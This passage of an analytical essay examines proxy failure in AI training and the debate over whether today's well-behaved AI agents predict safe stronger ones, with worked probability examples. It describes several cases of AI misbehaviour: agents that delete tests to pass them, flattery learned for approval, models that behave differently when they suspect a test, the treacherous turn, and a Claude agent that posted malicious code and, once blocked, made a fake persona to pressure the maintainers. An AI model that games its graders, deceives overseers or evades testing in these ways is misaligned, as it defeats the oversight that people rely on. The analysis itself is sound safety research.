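| Chance that the checker accepts an invalid proof | Valid share of accepted proofs, if 1 attempt in 10 is valid | The same, if 1 attempt in a million is valid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 92% | 0.01% |
| 1 in a million | almost 100% | 50% |
| 1 in a billion | almost 100% | 99.9% |

A grader that is wrong once in a hundred times is good enough for easy problems but useless for very hard ones. Selecting a one-in-a-million proof takes about 13.8 nats of optimization, more than Gao and colleagues applied with best-of-n, yet nearly every proof that the best checker in the table accepts is sound. Strong optimization therefore causes failure here only when the proxy's errors outnumber real successes, as deleted tests outnumbered proper fixes on the harder bug.

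OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the day after the release. A single sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI retire 3 manuscrits de maths produits par IA* (2026) reports that the company also corrected 14 manuscripts within 24 hours. Three withdrawals in 722 is 0.4%, which is a lower bound on the error rate because it reflects only one day of checking. As Chen notes, OpenAI itself warned that results without computer-checkable proofs might contain errors. In Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026), mathematicians who advise the company call the release "the beginning, not the completion".

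Lean catches mistakes inside an argument, such as a sign error, but it can't catch a faithful proof of the wrong statement. It verifies that a proof establishes the statement written in the code, but a person or a model must first translate the problem into that code. For example, the twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. Someone could carelessly translate this as "above every number N there are two different primes p and q with p − q ≤ 2." The inequality holds whenever q is larger than p, so the translated statement follows from Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. Lean would be right to accept the proof, but it has no bearing on the conjecture.

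Translation errors do more damage on hard problems, because a mistranslated problem may be far easier than the real one. Suppose a model can solve 2% of 1,000 hard problems, and 1% of the translations are trivially true by mistake. About 20 of the accepted proofs will be genuine and 10 spurious, even though the checker made no errors. Readers can catch many of the spurious proofs by examining the translated statement, which is usually much shorter than the proof.

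Mathematicians also want more from a proof than validity. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) reports complaints in August that OpenAI's earlier mathematical work fell short of academic standards. Proof checkers don't test for those standards. OpenAI replied that it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates to the paper.

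The mathematical results are encouraging for any task with a checker this good. They are much weaker evidence about agents that give advice or manage projects, because that work has no comparable checker.

### Low risk because of limited capabilities

Developers and outside evaluators have also published assessments that found little danger in current models. These mostly concern whether a model might cause a catastrophe through misaligned behaviour, so they bear only indirectly on proxies. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) does reason from weaker systems to stronger ones, arguing partly from experience with earlier models that severe, undetected misalignment is unlikely in the newer ones. It lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, says that Anthropic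 had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

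A model that can't cause a catastrophe will have the same clean record whether its proxies are good or bad, so the record can be evidence that this model is safe but not that a more capable one would be.

METR had already given this kind of reason in its 2025 review of Claude Opus 4, citing the model's limited capabilities and experience with previous models. The reason weakens as capabilities improve, and the measurement problems that Kinniment and colleagues describe may make evaluators slow to notice when it no longer applies. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

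Public use provides a different kind of evidence. In its March review of Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) rated the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions as very low but not negligible. It said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This is reasonable evidence about that model in ordinary use, but weaker evidence about settings that ordinary users rarely create. For example, one of the four security incidents occurred in January during a test of an early version of the same model, and Anthropic found it only in August. METR's statement was still correct, because the incident did not happen in public use.

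### Models that suspect a test

A clean test result is also less informative if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) summarises Anthropic's system card for its newest Mythos model. The model said it suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) found that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation.

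In the worst case, the model avoids every risky strategy whenever it suspects it may be in a test. Only the 4% of runs without this suspicion would then be informative, and a test with a reach of 90% would have an effective reach of less than 4%. But a model can suspect this and still act as it otherwise would. Testers can check by comparing runs with and without the suspicion, though the runs without it will be few and may come from unusual scenarios.

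A model that suspects it is being tested could also look worse than it is. In 2025, METR raised the possibility that models treat some evaluations as games in which finding an unconventional solution is part of the challenge. When Anthropic recreated one of the security incidents in a simulation, its newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying those results to the real world. Suspicion of testing adds uncertainty in both directions, but a developer who wants to rely on a clean result should worry mainly that suspicion made the model look better than it is.

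A model may also get a clean score because it was trained on something too similar to the test. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that it is hard to tell whether a company's training has merely taught its models to game alignment benchmarks. If it has, the benchmark has become another proxy, and a good score on it is weak evidence about the true goal.

### How cases reach the public

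Companies mostly decide which failures to describe. OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet about flattery that hundreds of millions of people might encounter, and goblins are easy to notice and not very embarrassing. A model that gave slightly worse medical advice because a reward model preferred confident answers might never produce a public report. Outside reviewers see more, but they can't always publish it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers.

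The published record overrepresents failures because people seldom write about a proxy that worked as intended, so we can't estimate a failure rate from a list of famous cases.

Developers also hold some models back. Anthropic's risk report covers an unreleased system called Model 2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, suggests that it may be specialised for internal tasks, or too capable or dangerous to release. Suppose that three of ten candidate models have a badly flawed proxy, and the developer withholds two of those after testing. The public then sees one bad model in eight, or 12.5%, when flawed proxies affected 30%. The 12.5% rate is the right one for deciding whether to trust a released model, but the 30% rate shows how often training against a proxy goes wrong.

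Even a company that wanted to publish every failure could miss many of them. METR compared two ways of finding cheating in the same set of runs by an earlier Claude model. Checking unusually high scores found three cases, and asking another model to review the runs found four. Two cases were found by both methods, so there were five distinct cases. If the methods miss cases independently, the standard estimate of the total is 3 × 4 / 2 = 6, which implies that both missed one case. The numbers are tiny, and both methods probably miss the same subtle cases, which would make the true total higher.

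These methods also check only for signs of cheating, so they would miss an agent that follows its instructions, leaves the scoring code alone and gets an excellent score for work that serves people badly.

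## What sceptics and worriers say would change their minds

Sceptics of AI risk count the good behaviour of today's agents as evidence that stronger agents will behave well too. Worriers mostly don't, because they would expect weak agents to behave well in any case. Each side has accused the other of holding a view that no observation could change.

### Danaher's objection and Yudkowsky's reply

*Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (Danaher, 2015) examines how the philosopher Nick Bostrom answers people who want to test an AI in a sealed environment before releasing it. Bostrom's answer is the treacherous turn, in which an unfriendly AI behaves well until it is too strong to stop.

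Danaher compares this with *sceptical theism*, a position in the philosophy of religion. Some atheists point to suffering that seems pointless, such as a deer dying alone in a forest fire. They infer that it probably is pointless, and so a good and all-powerful God probably doesn't exist. Sceptical theists reply that people know too little about possible goods to infer this. Danaher thinks Bostrom argues similarly that we can't infer an AI is benevolent from the fact that it seems so, because human understanding is limited and a superior mind may have long-term plans.

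Critics of sceptical theism say it has the absurd consequence that someone who finds a bleeding child tied to a tree could never be confident that rescuing the child wouldn't prevent some greater good. Bostrom's view may have a similar problem, because he allows that an AI might deliberately fail tests to conceal its abilities. Danaher says that if that is possible, IBM's Watson or a self-driving car could already be biding its time.

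Danaher sees two ways to respond. We could treat the treacherous turn argument like David Hume's doubt that the sun will rise tomorrow, which is logically sound but which everyone rightly ignores, and go on with cautious testing. Or we could accept the argument, but then we should be more alarmed than Bostrom is and stop AI research. Danaher leaves the choice open and asks the participants to settle how much weight a mere possibility deserves.

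Yudkowsky replies that a swindler hands over small sums as readily as an honest man would. He adds that it is easy to see why a con man would want to seem honest, whereas no equally simple argument shows how malaria serves a greater good. He would accept evidence from attempts to record an AI's thought processes in a form it can't erase, which could catch its first intention to hide something. He therefore rejects only the short-term outward behaviour of an agent that may be choosing what its testers see.

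Extremal Goodhart involves no such choice, so someone worried about it can't use the swindler analogy to dismiss a test that pushed an agent hard. The comparison with Hume doesn't fit either, because the worrier has a specific reason to doubt the extrapolation and can say what kind of test would reduce that doubt. But even a hard test may show little if the agent recognises tests and hides its usual behaviour.

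### The demand for predictions about present systems

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the AI company Mechanize, make a broader complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, their reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In that book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current training methods will give AIs strange goals, and that superintelligent AIs will kill everyone while pursuing them. Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about earlier systems, not for evidence of a hostile superintelligence. They call a theory that makes no such predictions "functionally unfalsifiable".

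Barnett and colleagues also argue that millions of people use AIs every day, often in situations that never appeared in training, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everybody. They add that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, observed problems and fixed them. Yudkowsky and Soares say that friendly behaviour is compatible with many hidden goals. Barnett and colleagues answer that a co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office could also secretly be a poisoner, but nobody should think so without specific evidence.

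The cookie example is persuasive because we already know a lot about colleagues. Many people have had the chance to poison an office, and almost none have done it. The cookies themselves are hardly evidence, since a poisoner would bring them too. We have no comparable record for agents much stronger than today's. The example therefore mainly shows the effect of a low prior probability, and the two sides disagree about what the prior should be for such agents.

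Extremal Goodhart can occur without anyone acting maliciously. For example, a colleague might change a cookie recipe each week to win more compliments. A little more sugar may improve the cookies, but the compliments may keep growing long after the extra sugar has started to do harm.

Barnett and colleagues might accept that example. They think the most plausible future risks are those that existing systems already show, such as sycophancy and reward hacking. They agree that proxies can fail, but doubt that the failures will be catastrophic or that developers will have no chance to correct them.

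### Replies from the worriers

S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, replies that no known model could take over or survive without people, so we learn little from none having tried. S.K. also argues that current models do show the predicted pattern, because they learn simple proxies for what their developers want, as when GPT-4o learned that flattery earned approval.

Barnett and colleagues regard such behaviour as human, and therefore as evidence against alien motives. They may be right, but extremal Goodhart doesn't require alien motives. Flattery is human, for example, and a system that optimizes for approval can still produce far too much of it.

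Researchers at MIRI argue that many problems won't appear in systems too weak to be dangerous, so developers will have to solve some of them at the first attempt that matters. In Yudkowsky's illustration, 24 things change between the setting where failures are observable and the one where they are fatal. Observers see early signs of twelve changes and foresee another six, which leaves six surprises. How worrying this is depends on how dangerous each surprise is. If each has an independent 10% chance of defeating the safeguards, the chance that at least one does is 47%. If each has a 1% chance, the figure is 6%.

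The philosopher Joe Carlsmith focuses on the change from situations in which an AI could not successfully go rogue to situations in which it could. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith 2025) calls the second kind "dangerous inputs". His plan starts by ensuring that the AI follows instructions on safe inputs, and aims for motives that would also prevent rogue behaviour on dangerous ones. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (Carlsmith 2025), a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that even an AI with alien motives can be safe if it follows instructions on the inputs that matter. Similarly, a proxy has to be accurate only where the agent's optimization will take it, though developers would still need to know where that is.

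Yudkowsky has also answered the demand for predictions by saying that endpoints are easier to predict than the points in between. A commenter on *MIRI 2024 communications strategy* accepts only part of this, arguing that people who forecast the climate of 2100 don't have to forecast tomorrow's weather, but they almost always have something to say about 2040 and 2070.

It is fair to demand intermediate predictions about extremal Goodhart from a worrier who expects model insufficiency, because that shows up as an early shortfall. The demand is less fair to a worrier who expects a change of regime. But even someone who expects sudden breaks can make a testable prediction about many proxies at once, such as how many will break when the agents in a set of simulations become more capable. The phase transitions that Pan and colleagues found show that researchers can run such tests.

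Barnett and colleagues' complaint also conflicts with their own evidence. If the worriers' theory predicts nothing about present systems, the good behaviour of those systems can't count against it. Barnett and colleagues seem to mean that the most natural form of the theory made a prediction that failed, and that its supporters now defend a vaguer form. That would be a fair criticism of the supporters, but it wouldn't make the vaguer form less probable.

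### Whether capable agents must chase the highest score

People who worry about stronger agents usually assume that greater ability means more pressure on the proxy. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, disputes this. He starts with an example in which selection does go wrong. A raffle winner rates all the prizes and takes the one with the highest rating. One prize is a book worth 10, and the others are widgets worth 1 each. The errors in the ratings are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 for the book and 4 for each widget.

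If the errors are independent, considering more options makes the outcome worse, because the chance that the winner is a widget rises from about 1.5% with one widget to 13% with ten, 68% with a hundred and over 99% with a thousand.

Turner accepts this, but he rejects the conclusion that any imperfect goal leads to disaster under enough optimization. He cares about his brother, presumably in an imperfect way. Yet he doesn't believe that if he gradually became far more intelligent, he would bring about a future his brother would hate. If he rated an astronomical number of plans and took the top one, it might well be terrible. But he knows this in advance, so he would choose in some other way. (Turner has since called his presentation of the argument somewhat confused.)

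The raffle can illustrate this too. Suppose the winner knows how large the errors are and that widgets differ only slightly in value, with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The best estimate of the value of a widget rated 15 is then only about 1.8, so the winner keeps the book. A more capable chooser can therefore consider more options without being misled by the errors.

Turner's argument shows that capable agents need not maximize a proxy, but it is less convincing as a forecast of what they will do. The correction in the raffle requires knowing the errors, and developers don't know the errors in the unexplored tail of a proxy. The raffle winner also wants a good prize, whereas an agent that cares only about the rating has no reason to correct for errors in it. The example of the brother is limited too, because no human has ever optimized as hard as the worriers have in mind,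 so it is another case of a weak optimizer avoiding the failure.

Paul Christiano fears that current training produces agents of that last kind. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers, and joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that he and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton warned in Toronto in November that such training rewards an AI for a high score and doesn't teach it to genuinely help people. The systems are learning to game the grading as they become more complex.

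Christiano's example was a Claude agent that posted malicious code on GitHub to complete a task during an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. When the software's maintainers blocked it, the agent created a second agent, posing as a user, to persuade them that the code was reasonable. This is some evidence against relying on agents to stop at ordinary plans, though it isn't extremal Goodhart, because the task had no extreme score to reach.

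Training also selects for high scores, even if the agent does no searching. Keeping the highest-scoring of 20 training runs applies about two nats of selection to the choice of agent. If one run produces a cautious agent that passes 70% of tests and another produces an agent that tries hundreds of tricks and passes 80%, a developer who looks only at the score will keep the second. Competition between companies adds to this pressure, since customers compare scores too. Competition can also reduce the pressure when the public notices a failure, as happened with ChatGPT's flattery, but it offers little protection against failures that nobody sees.

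### Christiano's forecast as a test

According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. In an interview for *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said the risk over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%.

Evidence about this forecast will accumulate slowly. Suppose someone has equal confidence in Christiano's 10% and a sceptic's 0.1%. A year without a takeover would lower their confidence in Christiano's figure only from 50% to 47%. Starting again from 50%, three years at full speed without one would lower their confidence in a forecast of even odds of a takeover to about 33%, if the sceptic's figure for that period is 0.3%.

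Christiano also relies on what he has already seen. Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, quotes him as saying that recent events are roughly what we might expect shortly before something really bad. How strongly those events support his worry also depends on how likely they would be if nothing very bad were coming. Sceptics could argue that they would still be quite likely, because developers who improve a technology by trial and error will keep encountering failures.

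Patel reports that Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models. But Christiano thinks no single current approach has more than a 50% chance of letting people control a superintelligence. Good behaviour from those next few generations should therefore change his mind only a little.

### What four possible observations should do

The last column of the table lists positions that people have stated. The other judgements are inferences, and the percentages come from invented probabilities.

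| Observation | Whom it should move | How far | What people have said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents stay clean after developers remove KL penalties and horizons grow tenfold | Worriers | Belief in a destructive tail falls from 50% to 33% if the test's reach is 50%, and hardly at all if agents pushed the proxy no further | Barnett and colleagues count good behaviour in everyday use as evidence; Christiano expects near-term fixes to help |
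| Someone predicts a turning point and a later experiment confirms it | Sceptics, on whether the failure is real; worriers, on whether anyone can foresee it | Confidence in the forecasting method rises from 50% to 94%, for similar systems | Barnett and colleagues ask for testable predictions about earlier systems |
| A long smooth trend suddenly breaks | Sceptics who rely on trends | Belief that trends are unreliable rises from 50% to 91% if researchers chose the trend in advance, and much less otherwise | Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect a sharp line between "before" and "after" |
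| In a deployed agent, an independent measure of the true goal falls while the proxy rises | Sceptics, on whether deployed systems show such failures | Almost all the way for that agent, but much less on whether catastrophe is likely | Barnett and colleagues already regard reward hacking as a plausible risk |

The first observation will be hard to make, because a tenfold increase would raise METR's estimate from 12 hours to 120. Few people can properly check work that would take an expert three weeks against the true goal.

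The second observation would be new, because Gao and colleagues' successful extrapolation to 60,000 samples concerned a score that was still rising. Suppose a forecaster measures the score over the first few nats and predicts that it will peak between 50 and 60. If the method works, the peak falls in that range 80% of the time, compared with 5% if it doesn't work and the peak could be anywhere up to 200 nats. A correct forecast would then have a likelihood ratio of 16 in favour of the method. It would confirm the danger and make it easier to avoid, so both sides would have to concede something.

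The figure for a sudden break assumes that 2% of trends break if extrapolation is generally reliable and 20% if it isn't, so one break in a trend that researchers chose beforehand has a likelihood ratio of ten. But someone who looks through 100 trends will find at least one break 87% of the time even if only 2% of trends break. Worriers who collect striking examples should therefore say how many trends they examined. Researchers have already seen phase transitions in small agents, so a break in a widely used model would add more evidence than another one in a simulation.

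Experimenters have repeatedly produced the fourth observation with fixed proxies, so it would be new only in a deployed agent. It would count as extremal Goodhart only if the proxy had tracked the true goal at lower scores. Otherwise, it might be ordinary reward hacking. If the true score fell gradually and the developer caught the decline early, sceptics could count the case as another successful repair. If the developer noticed only after months of rising proxy scores, the case would support the worriers' view that good scores can hide a growing failure.

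### Whether either side can absorb every result

Worriers can dismiss every clean result by saying the agent was too weak, and count every failure as confirmation. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, criticizes them as "persistently unable to update their priors".

Sceptics can likewise reply that a failure was rare, that it was a human sort of failure, or that the next version will fix it. A commenter on a copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay complained that when researchers demonstrate a dangerous behaviour, people dismiss the demonstration as artificial.

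Probability theory limits how far anyone can consistently count a failure as evidence while dismissing the absence of one. Suppose a worrier thinks there is a 50% chance that a destructive tail exists, and puts the chance of a failure this year at 40% if the tail exists and 5% if it doesn't. A failure would raise the 50% to 89%, so a year without one must lower it to 39%. A worrier who says that a year without a failure would not be evidence must think a failure almost equally likely with or without the tail. A failure could then be strong evidence only if the worrier considered it very unlikely either way, so the worrier couldn't claim to have expected it.

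The same rule applies to sceptics. Someone who treats each month without a failure as evidence of safety has to treat a failure as evidence of danger, even if the developer fixes it within a week. The quick fix is separate evidence about how well developers handle the failures they notice.

Yudkowsky says certain records of an AI's thinking would change his mind, while Barnett and colleagues want to see successful predictions. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarises a discussion between Ege Erdil, one of Barnett's co-authors, and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. One important disagreement was how relevant it is that current AIs mostly seem nice. Both made predictions for 2027, but these were about capabilities, so they won't settle what today's good behaviour shows about stronger systems. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AIs that can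 beat any video game on Steam and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

A bet on a proxy could be more useful. In the earlier example of two reinforcement-learning curves with very different peaks, both true scores are still rising at 16 nats but already differ by about 20%. A sceptic and a worrier could each write down the true score they expect at 16 nats, then find out who was closer well before either proxy did any harm. A worrier who expects a sudden break would need a different bet, such as one on how many of a hundred proxies will fail when agents gain new options.
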